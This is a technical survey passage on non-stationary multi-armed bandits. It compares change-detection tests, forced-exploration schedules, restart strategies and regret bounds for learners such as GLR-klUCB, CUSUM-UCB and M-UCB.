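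The minimum size of the set depends on what a play reveals. If an action selects 3 of 12 items and the learner sees the outcome of each selected item, four actions are enough to cover all twelve. If the learner sees only the sum of the three outcomes, a rise in one item can cancel a fall in another, so the probes must span the space of all possible selections. When an action selects 3 of 8 items, this takes 8 of the 56 possible actions. In a graph bandit with 12 arms in a ring, where playing an arm also reveals its two neighbors, four arms are enough. In one network with nine routes, each route contains a link that no other route uses, so the learner has to probe all nine.

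For a continuous range of actions, the set to probe is a grid. If the reward function is smooth enough for the grid's spacing, any change above a chosen size comes with a change of at least half that size at the nearest grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. If the learner sees a context before each choice and the actions share no structure, it must probe every action, so the method saves nothing. The test for a given context also gets data only when that context occurs.

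A covering set ensures that some probe's mean changes, but the change may be tiny. For example, a two-dimensional linear bandit could have probes (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.1), which are linearly independent but nearly parallel. If the second parameter rises by 0.3, the mean of the action (0, 1) also rises by 0.3, while the means of the probes change by 0 and 0.03. Since the delay grows with the inverse square of the change, detection with these probes takes about a hundred times as many samples as it would with (0, 1). Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that a spanning set does not guarantee a minimum size for the change in its probes' means, and they have to assume in their regret theorem that this size stays above zero.

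### Choosing which arm to probe

A rotation plays every probe equally often, whether or not it has changed. *Learning Where to Look* (Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of probe as a separate bandit problem. An observer samples one of several data streams at each step, and at an unknown time some of the streams change by different amounts. The observer wants to sample the stream that changed most, since it yields the most evidence per sample.

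If the distributions before and after the change are known, the log-likelihood ratio of each observation can serve as a reward. After the change, its average is highest for the stream with the largest divergence. UCB learns to sample that stream, and a CUSUM adds up the ratios. UCB has to restart every W steps, because otherwise it would settle on whichever stream looked best before the change and rarely sample the others.

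To leading order, the worst-case delay is log M divided by the largest divergence among the changed streams, where M is the mean time to false alarm, and no procedure can do better. Suppose one of ten normal streams with standard deviation 1 shifts by 1 and M is 1,000. The formula gives about 14 steps, whereas rotating through the streams with a separate test on each takes about 140, because only one sample in ten comes from the stream that changed. The proof treats W as large, so the comparison is rough for such a short delay.

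A greedy rule keeps sampling a stream until its evidence reaches the threshold or drops below zero, so it can stay on a slightly changed stream for a long time without ever reaching the one that changed most. In the paper's simulations, with two small shifts and one large one among ten streams, the UCB rules had shorter delays than both the greedy rule and the rotation at the same false-alarm rate.

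A bandit learner doesn't know the distributions, so Huang and colleagues also try a version that uses each stream's Bernoulli GLR statistic divided by its number of samples. In simulations with rewards between 0 and 1, it again beat the rotation, by a margin that widened as false alarms became rarer. This version has no proof yet. The simulations measure only the detection delay, whereas in a bandit every pull of a poor arm also adds regret.

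Gerogiannis and colleagues test a similar rule inside a complete learner, where it decides only which action fills a forced slot. The rule groups the forced slots into blocks and starts each block by playing every probe once. In the remaining slots it plays the probe j with the highest value of

$$\frac{G_j}{N_j}+s_j\sqrt{\frac{a\log u}{n_j}},$$

where $G_j$ is the probe's GLR statistic and $N_j$ its number of samples since the last restart, u is the position in the block, $n_j$ counts the probe's plays within the block, $s_j$ measures how much its statistic has been fluctuating, and a is a small constant. In their experiments a block was one and a half times as long as the list of probes. With ten probes, that leaves 5 of every 15 forced slots for the rule to assign. A changed probe can get at most 6 of the 15 slots, four times its share under a rotation.

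They compared the two on linear bandits in which the test saw only the forced plays.

| Rounds | Regret, rotation | Regret, adaptive | Changes detected, rotation | Changes detected, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,055 | 3,083 | 5.1 | 6.3 |
| 200,000 | 8,176 | 7,775 | 9.5 | 10.1 |
| 500,000 | 13,975 | 12,251 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,989 | 18,320 | 13.1 | 13.9 |

The adaptive rule cut the mean detection delay, among detected changes, from 1,624 rounds to 1,030 on the shortest horizon and from 7,482 to 3,288 on the longest. Regret improved by at most 13%, and did not improve on the 50,000-round horizon. These figures are averages over 15 runs on the two shorter horizons and 10 on the two longer ones. The test couldn't use the learner's own plays, so the experiment probably overstates the gain for a learner whose test uses every reward.

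### Whether forced plays pay

In most experiments, fewer forced plays gave lower regret. Besson and colleagues compared a constant rate with the rising one on a problem the size of the running example (3 arms, 20,000 rounds and 4 change-points), where only one arm changed at each change-point. The regret of GLR-klUCB with global restart was 609 with the constant rate and 460 with the rising one, although the rising rate led to slightly fewer restarts (2.1 instead of 2.5 per run). Besson and colleagues attribute the improvement to fewer forced plays before the early alarms.

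They then tested every learner with its rate multiplied by 1, 0.5 and 0.1 on thousands of random problems with 5 arms, up to 6 changes and 20,000 rounds. At each change-point, each arm changed with probability one half, by between 0.05 and 0.3.

| Learner | Full rate | Half | One tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLR-klUCB, global restart | 611 | 404 | 252 |
| GLR-klUCB, local restart | 691 | 462 | 284 |
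| CUSUM with klUCB | 973 | 640 | 347 |
| Two-window test with klUCB | 1,070 | 716 | 415 |
| klUCB without tests or forced plays | 515 | 515 | 515 |

At the full rate, plain klUCB beat all the learners that test for changes. Besson and colleagues point out that in some of the problems the best arm may never change, so klUCB does well and incurs no regret from forced plays. At a tenth of the rate, all of the learners that test for changes beat klUCB, and GLR-klUCB with global restart had about half of klUCB's regret.

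Regret falls almost entirely because the learner makes fewer forced plays. For the two learners with a constant rate of forced plays, cutting the rate to a tenth removes about 2,200 of them and lowers regret by about 640. That is 0.3 per play removed, which is plausible for playing an arm at random in these problems. Detection was barely worse. GLR-klUCB with global restart went from 3.1 restarts per run to 2.9. One likely reason is that the reward distribution of the arm the learner is playing changes at about half of the change-points, and the test then gets a sample from that arm in every round.

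The main experiments of Gerogiannis and colleagues use almost no forced plays. For a linear bandit with 10 probes and 50,000 rounds, their formula gives a starting rate of about 0.00006. After playing each probe once, the learner would not repeat the cycle for about 165,000 rounds, more than three times the length of the run. The test also uses the learner's own plays, which must have produced nearly all the detections. The good results therefore provide little evidence about the covering sets.

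Huang and colleagues (2025) found that α₀ = 0.05 worked better than 0.1 over 100,000 rounds. To test whether zero would be better still, they ran klUCB with the Bernoulli GLR test for ten million rounds, with about 126 changes per run.

| | α₀ = 0.05 | No forced plays |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 20,729 | 22,260 |
| Standard deviation across runs | 3,531 | 6,533 |
| Changes detected | 121.8 | 120.9 |
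| Mean delay, in rounds | 35.2 | 35.2 |

They conclude that forced plays are worth keeping on long horizons. The evidence for a lower mean is weak, because each version had only 20 runs and the difference of about 1,500 is slightly smaller than its standard error, if the runs were independent. A mean delay of 35 rounds also implies that almost all detections came from arms the learner was already playing, since even at the end of the run the schedule forced a play of a given arm only about once in 3,000 rounds. The difference in spread is more suggestive, because the standard deviation nearly doubled without forced plays, as it would if a few runs missed the rise of a neglected arm and kept playing a worse one over a long segment.

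## Restarting UCB and klUCB

When a test raises an alarm, the learners in this section erase some or all of their recorded rewards, because part of that record is out of date. They all run the loop from the first section (choose an arm, observe its reward, test, restart after an alarm) but implement its steps differently.

| Learner | Test | Forced plays | Restart | Must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
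| Adapt-EvE | Page-Hinkley, on the arm that looks best | none | all arms, or a trial period | allowance, threshold |
| CUSUM-UCB | two-sided CUSUM | random, constant rate | the arm with the alarm | smallest change, N, T |
| M-UCB | two windows | rotation, constant rate | all arms | smallest change, N, T |
| GLR-klUCB | Bernoulli GLR | rotation, rate rises with each alarm | either | T |
| Detection-augmented procedures | any suitable test, such as GLR or GSR | rotation, rate rises with each alarm | all arms | T |

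Adapt-EvE uses UCB-Tuned, a version of UCB that gives a smaller bonus to arms whose rewards vary little. Adapt-EvE tests only the arm that looks best, and only for a fall, so in the running example it would respond to arm 2's falls but rely on UCB-Tuned to respond to the rises.

M-UCB counts rounds from the last alarm, so its rotation starts over after a restart and every arm gets a play right away. Its bonus is $\sqrt{2\log u/n_a}$, where $u$ is the number of rounds since the alarm. This is twice the narrow bonus used in the calculations here, so an arm needs about four times as many plays before its index falls to a given level. Besson and colleagues replaced UCB with klUCB in all the learners they compared, so their results do not reflect this difference in the bonus.

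CUSUM-UCB's test needs M rewards from an arm before it can start, and forced plays alone would supply them too slowly. Liu and colleagues therefore have the learner play each arm M times in a row at the beginning and again after each alarm on that arm. With M = 200, the opening takes 600 rounds and adds 100 to the regret.

The detection-augmented procedures of Huang and colleagues need the horizon T to set the exploration rate and the error probabilities. If T is unknown, the learner can guess a horizon and restart with twice the guess each time it reaches the guessed horizon.

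### An alarm, round by round

In this example, UCB uses the Bernoulli GLR test, the practical threshold, global restart and a forced play of each arm every 39 rounds. Rewards from forced plays count towards the indices. By round 4,000, arm 1 has had about 3,794 plays and arms 2 and 3 have had 103 each. Their indices are about 0.73, 0.70 and 0.60, respectively.

Arm 2's mean now rises to 0.8. Its index overtakes arm 1's near round 4,700, and the detector raises an alarm at about round 4,900. By then arm 2's index is 0.81 and arm 1's is 0.73, so the learner has already found the best arm. The restart erases 4,900 rewards, although only arm 2's 103 oldest were out of date.

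The learner then plays each arm once. After three rounds the bonus is 0.74, so an arm whose first reward was 1 has index 1.74 and an arm whose first reward was 0 has index 0.74. These indices depend almost entirely on luck. The table shows how the plays are split among the arms as the averages settle, assuming each average equals the arm's mean and leaving out forced plays. It includes the restart that follows the fall in arm 2's mean at round 8,000.

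| Rounds since restart | After the rise: plays of arms 1, 2, 3 | Regret | After the fall: plays of arms 1, 2, 3 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28, 65, 7 | 5 | 74, 16, 10 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 129, 855, 16 | 19 | 923, 51, 26 | 18 |
| End of segment | 213, 2,866, 21 | 30 | 3,807, 76, 37 | 26 |

The best arm gets about two thirds of the first 100 plays after the rise and about three quarters after the fall. In a single run, a few unlucky rewards can delay this considerably.

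The restart after the rise adds about 30 to the regret and brings no immediate benefit, since UCB would have gone on playing arm 2 without it. The restart after the fall helps much more. The learner is playing arm 2 in nearly every round when its mean drops to 0.5, so the test quickly gathers samples of that arm and raises the alarm after about 80 rounds. The delay adds 16 to the regret and relearning adds 26, whereas the UCB learner without restarts in the first section incurred about 300 at the same point.

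A learner could try to avoid the unnecessary restarts by first checking whether the best arm has changed. Exp3.R (2015), for example, restarts only when its test finds that a poor arm has become the best. Huang and colleagues decided against such a check because, they argue, identifying the best arm after a change takes about as much effort as learning the new segment from scratch.

### Restarting one arm or all of them

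A local restart erases only the record of the arm on which the test raised the alarm. After the rise in the example, this would remove arm 2's 287 rewards and keep arm 1's 4,487 and arm 3's 126. The learner then does not need to explore arms 1 and 3 again, which avoids nearly all of the regret of 30. After the fall, arm 1's long record keeps its index at about 0.73. Arm 2 gets about 77 plays before the segment ends, and the regret is 15 instead of 26.

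These savings depend on the other arms' records still being accurate. Suppose arm 3's mean had also risen at round 4,000, from 0.4 to 0.9. When the alarm on arm 2 comes at round 4,900, arm 3 has had 23 forced plays since the change, and its index is still only about 0.68. A local restart doesn't reset that index, so the learner keeps playing arm 2. Arm 3's own test needs about five more forced plays, or 200 rounds, to detect the change, and the wait adds 20 to the regret. A global restart would have reset all three arms 200 rounds earlier.

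Besson and colleagues compared the two kinds of restart in GLR-klUCB on two problems. In Problem 1, from the previous section, a single arm changes each time. Problem 2 has the same size, but all three arms change each time. They averaged each regret over 1,000 runs.

| | Problem 1: regret | Restarts | Problem 2: regret | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global, rising rate | 460 | 2.1 | 443 | 4.0 |
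| Local, rising rate | 465 | 2.4 | 447 | 5.8 |
| Global, constant rate | 609 | 2.5 | 501 | 4.0 |
| Local, constant rate | 602 | 2.9 | 506 | 5.2 |

The differences are around 1% in every row. On Problem 1 they are within about two standard errors, if the reported spreads are standard deviations. On Problem 2 a global restart needs one alarm per change-point to clear every record. Local restarts would need 12 alarms to do the same and got about half that many, so some records stayed out of date. The resulting gap grows with the horizon. Over 100,000 rounds, regret on Problem 2 was 989 with global restart and 1,058 with local restart, while on Problem 1 it was 1,420 and 1,403.

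The estimates above suggest that local restart should save 10 to 30 per alarm when one arm changes at a time, but Problem 1 shows no gain with the rising exploration rate. One reason may be that GLR-klUCB raises its rate of forced plays after every alarm on any arm, so the more frequent local restarts bring more forced plays. With a constant rate, local restart did slightly better.

On the random problems of the previous section, global restart had a clearer advantage. Local restart had 13 to 14% higher regret at the full exploration rate, half of it and a tenth of it. Since the gap barely changed when forced plays were cut tenfold, the exploration schedule cannot be the main cause. Each arm in these problems changed with probability one half at every change-point, so an alarm on one arm was good evidence that others had changed too.

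Huang and colleagues conclude from these results that a learner without prior information about the changes should restart globally. Local restart would do better with many arms that change one at a time, because the regret from relearning every arm grows with the number of arms. Hartland, Baskiotis and colleagues (2007), in *Change Point Detection and Meta-Bandits for Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, measured this growth for Adapt-EvE on the six-problem benchmark of the 2006 paper. With 5 arms, Adapt-EvE had a total regret of 43,100, against 209,800 for UCB-Tuned without restarts. With 50 arms, their regrets were similar, at 222,100 and 219,500. The best arm also changed more often in the 50-arm problems, so the learner had to relearn more often as well as relearn more arms each time.

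### The clock in the exploration bonus

UCB's bonus contains log t, where t is the number of rounds so far. After a global restart, M-UCB and GLR-klUCB both replace t with the natural choice, the number of rounds since the restart. After local restarts, the arms' records start at different rounds, and the two learners that restart locally replace t with different quantities.

CUSUM-UCB uses one clock for all arms, which counts the rewards in their current records. GLR-klUCB gives each arm its own clock, which counts the rounds since that arm's last restart. In the example, a local restart of arm 2 at round 4,900 lowers CUSUM-UCB's clock from 4,900 to 4,613. In GLR-klUCB, the same restart resets arm 2's clock to zero and leaves the clocks of arms 1 and 3 at 4,900.

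The restarted arm therefore gets almost the full bonus in CUSUM-UCB and a small one at first in GLR-klUCB. This matters if its first rewards are unlucky. Suppose that arm 2, now with mean 0.8, gives k rewards of 0 in a row after the restart. Its klUCB index with GLR-klUCB's clock is then

$$1-u^{-1/k},$$

where u is the number of rounds since the restart. Arm 1's index is about 0.73, so arm 2 has to wait until round 4 after one reward of 0, until round 14 after two and until round 50 after three. Three in a row happen less than 1% of the time, and each round of waiting costs only 0.1. With CUSUM-UCB's clock, klUCB would keep playing arm 2 until it had given seven rewards of 0 in a row.

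The shorter clock leads to less regret when the restarted arm is poor. After the fall at round 8,000, about 43 plays of arm 2 in the first 100 rounds are enough to bring its UCB index below arm 1's under GLR-klUCB's clock. Under CUSUM-UCB's clock it takes about 80 plays, which adds 7 to the regret. By the end of the segment, the number of plays is roughly the same under both clocks.

CUSUM-UCB itself plays an arm M times in a row after an alarm, regardless of the clock. With M = 200, these plays of arm 2 after its mean falls add 40 to the regret, compared with 26 for relearning all three arms after a global restart. The CUSUM's shorter detection delay, about 43 rounds instead of 80, makes up part of the difference.

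UCB with either clock differs from standard UCB. Besson and colleagues point out that with separate clocks, each index uses a different exploration rate, so the learner compares bounds with different confidence levels. A common clock avoids this, but its value depends on when past alarms happened and therefore on the rewards. The published analysis of CUSUM-UCB handles this dependence incorrectly.

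### Shared and separate histories

GLR-klUCB and M-UCB use the rewards from forced plays in both the test and the learner. The detection-augmented procedures keep one list for the test, with every reward since the last restart, and another for the learner, with only the rewards from plays it chose itself.

Huang and colleagues keep the lists separate so that their proof can reuse known regret bounds. A regret bound for UCB on a stationary problem assumes that the learner chose every arm in its record. With separate lists, this holds between restarts because the record leaves out the forced plays, so the bound applies unchanged to a shorter problem. The same is true of any other learner with a known bound. If the record included forced plays, the learner's choices would differ from those the bound covers, and the bound would need a new proof. Letting the test use the learner's rewards doesn't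 cause this problem.

The new proof is not always hard. Cao and colleagues give one for M-UCB, which shares its rewards, by adapting the classical UCB argument. That argument limits how many times an arm is played before its average is reliable, and shows that UCB rarely plays a poor arm after that. Each forced play of an arm raises that limit by one, and the rest of the argument still holds because a reward is equally informative whether UCB chose the play or it was forced. Keeping the rewards separate avoids repeating this work for each learner. Huang and colleagues ran their procedures with UCB, klUCB and MOSS, another index-based learner for stationary problems.

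In practice, the separation roughly doubles the regret from forced plays and stops those plays from helping the learner find a better arm. After arm 2's rise at round 4,000, a UCB learner with its own list has 77 old rewards from arm 2. If the next reward is 0, the learner will not choose the arm again for more than 1,000 rounds unless an alarm restarts it. The test has about 180 old rewards from arm 2 and needs about 108 new ones to raise an alarm. Forced plays alone would take 4,200 rounds to supply them, which is longer than the segment. If the next few rewards are 1s instead, the learner moves to arm 2 by itself and the alarm comes soon after.

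Huang and colleagues compared GLR-klUCB with their own combination of the Bernoulli GLR test and klUCB in simulations and found almost no difference. On the 100,000-round problems that they also used to compare the GLR and GSR tests, the separate version had lower regret at every level of change, but by less than 1%. They ran it with α₀ = 0.05 and GLR-klUCB with 0.1, so it made forced plays at half the rate. The comparison therefore cannot show how much regret separation adds at equal exploration.

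### What a false alarm costs

A false alarm makes the learner relearn the arms when nothing has changed. With a global restart at round 2,000 of the example, UCB has to explore arms 2 and 3 again, and by round 4,000 it has lost about 18 more than it would have without the restart. The test also loses its data, so at round 4,000 it has only about 64 rewards from arm 2. It needs 77 to detect the rise, so it will probably miss it. The lost data affects UCB less, because a short record of arm 2 is also quick to correct.

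A local restart adds less regret if the false alarm falls on the best arm, because playing that arm again adds none. The best arm is also played most, so it has the most opportunities for a false alarm. This helps explain a result of Besson and colleagues on Problem 1. CUSUM with klUCB and the smaller allowance of 0.05 restarted 11.1 times in 20,000 rounds with only 4 changes, but its regret was 752, against 998 for klUCB without restarts. Over 100,000 rounds it restarted 28.5 times and still had less than half of klUCB's regret. A false alarm on a poor arm adds more regret in CUSUM-UCB, because the algorithm then plays that arm M times in a row. In the first segment, 200 plays of arm 3 add 60 to the regret.

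The Meta-Bandit version of Adapt-EvE tries to undo false alarms. After an alarm, it starts a second learner with an empty record while the old learner keeps its own. For the next 1,000 rounds, a third learner, running UCB-Tuned, treats these two as arms and chooses which one picks each play. The one with the higher average reward then takes over, so if the alarm was false, Adapt-EvE returns to the old record. It doesn't detect a second change during the trial, but the new learner can adapt quickly because its record is short.

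The simpler alternative multiplies every arm's play count by a factor γ at each alarm and keeps the averages, which widens the bonuses. Hartland and colleagues found in 2006 that γ = 0.95 worked best, with a total regret of 39,800, compared with 46,000 for a full restart (γ = 0). A factor of 0.95 widens each bonus by less than 3%, so a single alarm barely changes the learner's behavior. The 2007 paper reports that γ = 0 worked best, because larger values set off several alarms in a row before the learner moves to a new arm.

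In the 2007 experiments, Meta-Bandit had a total regret of 37,700, against 40,900 for the full restart. Hartland and colleagues attribute its lead on problems with irregular changes to better recovery from false alarms. Their problem with constant rewards does not support this explanation. Every alarm there is false, yet Meta-Bandit had a regret of 2,500 and the full restart only 400, the same as UCB-Tuned without any test. Each trial adds regret because the third learner must keep trying the new learner long enough to reject it.

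## How false alarms and detection delays add up to regret

In the last section's example, the delay after a fall added about 16 to the regret, relearning three arms added 26, and a false alarm added 18. A regret bound limits the total regret from such causes in every problem that meets its conditions. Huang and colleagues prove a bound for any suitable pair of learner and test, with a separate term for each cause.

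### Five sources of regret

Let C be the largest suboptimality gap, which is 0.4 in the running example. Let $\delta_F$ be the probability that the test on one arm raises a false alarm within T samples, and D the latency in samples of one arm, which the test exceeds with probability at most $\delta_D$. Write $R_B(n)$ for the learner's worst-case regret over n rounds of a stationary problem. With forced plays in rotation, D samples take at most $D\lceil A/\alpha\rceil$ rounds. If successive changes lie far enough apart for each to be detected before the next (the separation condition), then

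$$R_T \le \underbrace{CTA(N+1)\,\delta_F}_{\text{false alarms}} + \underbrace{CTN\,\delta_D}_{\text{late detections}} + \underbrace{(N+1)\,R_B\!\Big(\tfrac{T}{N+1}\Big)}_{\text{learner}} + \underbrace{CN\Big\lceil\tfrac{A}{\alpha}\Big\rceil D}_{\text{delay}} + \underbrace{C\big[\alpha T+(N+1)A\big]}_{\text{forced plays}} .$$

Huang and colleagues prove this one segment at a time. A segment goes well if the tests detected every earlier change within the latency and no test raises a false alarm before the segment ends. Each of the A tests can raise a false alarm after every restart, so the probability of any false alarm by the end of segment k is at most $Ak\delta_F$. The probability of a late detection is at most $(k-1)\delta_D$, without the factor A, because a change is detected in time if the test on the arm with the largest change raises its alarm in time, even if a test on another arm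 raises one earlier.

In a segment with no false alarm and a timely detection, each round before the change is detected adds at most $C$ to the regret, as does each forced play. The learner's stationary regret bound applies to the remaining rounds because the learner doesn't record the forced plays. That bound is concave in the number of rounds, so its total over all segments is largest when the segments are equally long, which gives $(N+1)R_B(T/(N+1))$. For UCB and klUCB, $R_B(n)$ is of order $\sqrt{An\log n}$, so this total is of order $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$.

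The table shows the formula's values for the example, with klUCB as the learner, α = 0.077, and both error probabilities set to $1/\sqrt T$ = 0.007. The delay D is 104 samples, which is typical of the Bernoulli GLR test with its practical threshold.

| Term | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| False alarms | 849 |
| Late detections | 226 |
| Learner | 2,231 |
| Delay | 6,490 |
| Forced plays | 623 |

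The terms of the bound sum to about 10,400, more than the 8,000 a learner would lose if it lost 0.4 in every round. GLR-klUCB lost 460 on a problem of this size. The bound is useful for showing how regret grows with T, N and A, and which settings reduce one term but increase another, but it does not predict regret at 20,000 rounds.

### Why one missed change costs the whole horizon

Huang and colleagues assume that if anything goes wrong in a segment, the learner loses C in every round of that segment and all later ones. In the example, the false alarm added only 18 to the regret, but it also left the test on arm 2 with too few old rewards to detect the next rise. After a missed change, the record mixes rewards from two distributions, so the latency guarantee, which assumes a single change after a clean record, no longer applies to the next change. Without a guarantee, the proof has to allow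 for a learner that never recovers.

This added regret is why Huang and colleagues let the error probabilities shrink with T, setting $\delta_F = \delta_D = T^{-\gamma}$ with γ > 1. The terms for false alarms and late detections then sum to at most order $ANT^{1-\gamma}$, which goes to zero as T grows if the number of changes is fixed. Setting γ = 1 is enough for the regret rate, since the terms are then at most of order $AN$, which is smaller than $\sqrt{ANT}$ whenever $AN < T$.

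A larger γ lengthens the latency, which is of order $(1+2\gamma)\log T$ for a good test. Raising γ from 1 to 2 makes the guaranteed latency at most about two thirds longer, while the probability of an error falls by a factor of T.

Besson and colleagues allow any γ above 1/2 for GLR-klUCB. The errors then add about $ANT^{1-\gamma}$ to the regret, which grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$ if N is fixed. If N grows too, γ has to be larger. With N of order $\sqrt T$, for example, the errors stay below $\sqrt{NT}$ only if γ is at least 3/4. Both groups use γ = 1/2 in their simulations, and Huang and colleagues report that values above 1 were too cautious in practice.

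Simulations by Huang and colleagues also show how pessimistic the regret assigned to a missed change is. They counted how many change-points in a row a learner missed before its next detection. The count was between 2 and 3 when changes came at least 1,000 rounds apart on average, and it was 1 over ten million rounds with changes about 79,000 rounds apart. The learners missed long runs, of 17 to 54 changes, only when changes came every 32 rounds. A proof that accounted for learners recovering after missed changes would have to follow the test statistic through several changes at once, which Huang and colleagues leave for future work.

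### Balancing forced plays against delay

The exploration rate α appears in two terms that pull in opposite directions. Forced plays take up about αT rounds, and the delays take up about NAD/α rounds. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{NAD}{T}}, \qquad\text{where both equal } \sqrt{NATD}.$$

Since D is of order log T, the rate should be of order $\sqrt{NA\log T/T}$, which makes the two terms together of order $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$. The learner's own regret is of the same order, so none of the three terms dominates as T grows.

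Replacing D with log T = 9.9 in the example gives the rate α = 0.077 from the section on forced plays, and each term is then about 1,540 rounds. The total is fairly flat near its minimum. Doubling or halving the rate raises the total by a quarter, and a rate four times too high or too low roughly doubles it.

However, this calculation drops a large constant. A test that needs 104 samples instead of 9.9 would require a rate of 0.25, or a forced play in every fourth round. Yet Besson and colleagues got their lowest regret with a tenth of the standard rate. The balance overstates the regret from delay because it assumes that all of the test's samples come from forced plays and that the learner loses C in every round until the alarm. The theory gives the order of α in T and N, but the constant has to come from experiments.

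Liu and colleagues give a result that shows where the square root of T comes from. Without forced plays, their regret bound for a UCB learner with any test is of order

$$(N+F)\log T + N D',$$

where F is the expected number of false alarms and D′ the expected delay in rounds. If F were at most of order N and D′ of order log T, regret would grow only like N log T. Yu and Mannor achieved this in 2009 for a learner that can also look up past rewards of arms it didn't play. A bandit learner cannot do this, and the cost of forced plays raises its regret from a logarithm to a square root.

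### Tuning without knowing the number of changes

The rising rate of GLR-klUCB, $\alpha_k = \alpha_0\sqrt{kA\log T/T}$ after k − 1 alarms, gives regret of the same order without N. If every change leads to exactly one alarm, the rate never exceeds $\alpha_{N+1}$, so the number of forced plays is at most about

$$\alpha_{N+1}T = \alpha_0\sqrt{(N+1)AT\log T}.$$

The delays are longer for the early changes, when the rate is still low. Their total is

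$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{AD}{\alpha_k} = \frac{D}{\alpha_0}\sqrt{\frac{AT}{\log T}}\,\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sqrt k} \;\le\; \frac{2D}{\alpha_0}\sqrt{\frac{ANT}{\log T}} .$$

The last step uses $1/\sqrt1+\dots+1/\sqrt N \le 2\sqrt N$. With D of order log T, both totals are again of order $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$.

In the example, again with log T for D and $\alpha_0$ = 1, the algorithm makes about 1,290 forced plays with the rising rate, compared with 1,540 with the constant rate that uses N. The four delays last 771, 545, 445 and 385 rounds, or about 2,150 together, compared with 1,540. The total of forced plays and delays is 12% higher with the rising rate. For many evenly spaced changes the excess approaches one third, which is small given that the rising rate doesn't require guessing N.

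Gerogiannis and colleagues extend the theorem to bandits with many related actions by replacing A with the number of probes in the covering set. Their rate also grows like $\sqrt k$, but they divide it by $\log^2T$, which is why their experiments contain almost no forced plays. Their bound still holds because they ignore powers of log T. The lower rate lengthens the delays, which makes the delay term of order $\sqrt T\log^3T$ for fixed N and a fixed number of probes. At their horizon of 50,000 rounds, $\log^3T$ is about 1,270, so the guarantee is vacuous.

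The theorem still improves the best known rate for some kinds of bandit. In generalized linear bandits, where the mean reward is a fixed curve applied to a linear function of the action, the previous bound grew like $N^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ and required prior knowledge about the changes. The new bound grows like $\sqrt{NT}$ without that knowledge, as long as the changes are detectable and well separated.

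### The bounds of the individual learners

| Learner | Regret of order | Needs N | Needs the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM-UCB | $A\sqrt{NT\log(T/N)}$ (faulty proof) | yes | yes |
| M-UCB | $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$ | yes | yes |
| GLR-klUCB, global restart | $\sqrt{ANT\log T}/\Delta^2$ | no | no |
| Detection-augmented procedures | $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$ for fixed Δ | no | no |

All four learners need T, and all four bounds assume some form of separation between changes. Δ is the size of the hardest change to detect, and the constants in the bounds without Δ depend on it in a similar way.

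In Liu and colleagues' analysis of CUSUM-UCB, a false alarm adds only the regret from one round of relearning, the M opening plays and another delay, whereas Huang and colleagues count the rest of the horizon as lost. Liu and colleagues can therefore allow a number of false alarms proportional to N, for which a threshold of order log(T/N) is enough, so their bound has log(T/N) where the others have log T.

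Liu and colleagues treat the number of arms, $A$, as a constant. Summing their bound over the arms gives a factor of $A$ instead of $\sqrt A$, because they bound the plays of each arm separately, which counts each delay once per arm. Besson and colleagues write their theorem in a similar way but count each delay only once when they work out its order. This is valid because a learner plays one arm per round, so a delay of 500 rounds affects at most 500 plays, however many arms there are.

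Cao and colleagues split the regret of M-UCB into four parts: the learner's regret, forced plays, delay, and a constant of 3 per segment for all false alarms and missed changes. The constant is small because their threshold keeps the probability of each error near 1/T and an error loses at most T, so each adds about 1. In the example with a window of 800, the terms for forced plays and delay would total about 39,000, nearly twice the number of rounds, even if the theorem's conditions held.

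Besson and colleagues show that GLR-klUCB detects all N changes on time and without false alarms except with probability $\delta\,[(A+1)N+A]$. Their proof bounds klUCB's plays of each poor arm directly, with forced plays included in the record, rather than treating the learner as a separate part. They also give a gap-dependent regret bound, in which each poor arm adds about log T divided by its gap in every segment. Their bounds for local restart are slightly weaker.

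AdSwitch reaches a similar rate, $\sqrt{ANT\log T}$, without knowing N and without the factor $1/\Delta^2$. However, its tests take on the order of $AT^4$ operations, and Besson and colleagues could run a simplified version only up to 5,000 rounds. Exp3.R doesn't need to know N either, but its regret grows in proportion to N instead of $\sqrt N$. Liu and colleagues report that no regret bound is known for Adapt-EvE.

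MASTER (Wei and Luo, 2021) is the best-known alternative to the modular theorem. It runs a stationary learner and restarts it when the rewards are inconsistent with the learner's regret bound. Huang and colleagues cite work showing that MASTER's test cannot raise an alarm when the horizon is below 143 billion rounds. Gerogiannis and colleagues reported in 2026 that an error in the regret analysis invalidates the published proof, and they now compare against MASTER only in experiments.

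### The error in the CUSUM-UCB proof

In a footnote, Besson and colleagues point out a mistake in the analysis of CUSUM-UCB. It concerns the learner rather than the test. Liu and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound how often an arm's average strays from its mean by more than the bonus. For n rewards with mean μ, where n is fixed in advance, the inequality says that

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat\mu_n \ge \mu + x) \le e^{-2nx^2}.$$

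Liu and colleagues substitute the bonus $x=\sqrt{\log n_t/n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of rewards in the arm's record and $n_t$ is the number in all records. This gives $n_t^{-2}$, which they sum over the rounds.

But $n_a$ isn't fixed in advance. The learner plays an arm more often after good rewards than after bad ones, so the number of rewards depends on their values. Suppose a learner flips a fair coin once, and flips it again only if the first flip gave 1. Whenever the record contains a single flip, that flip is 0, and the average is 0 instead of 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover an average whose sample size is chosen this way. $n_t$ is also random because it drops whenever a test raises an alarm, so the claimed probability bound is random too.

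The proof handles the random $n_a$ in the standard way, by adding up the probabilities of an unlucky average over all values of $n_a$ from 1 to $n_t$, which turns $n_t^{-2}$ into $n_t^{-1}$. If $n_t$ simply counted the rounds of a 4,000-round segment, this would raise the allowance for unlucky averages from about 3 plays per poor arm to about 18, an increase that is negligible next to the square-root terms.

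Local restarts make the random $n_t$ harder to handle. An alarm on arm 2 lowers the clock for arm 1 while arm 1's record continues, and the time of that alarm depends on which arms the learner played and therefore on arm 1's rewards. A repaired proof would have to cover the possible sequences of alarms as well as the possible numbers of rewards. Global restarts avoid this problem because all records begin together.

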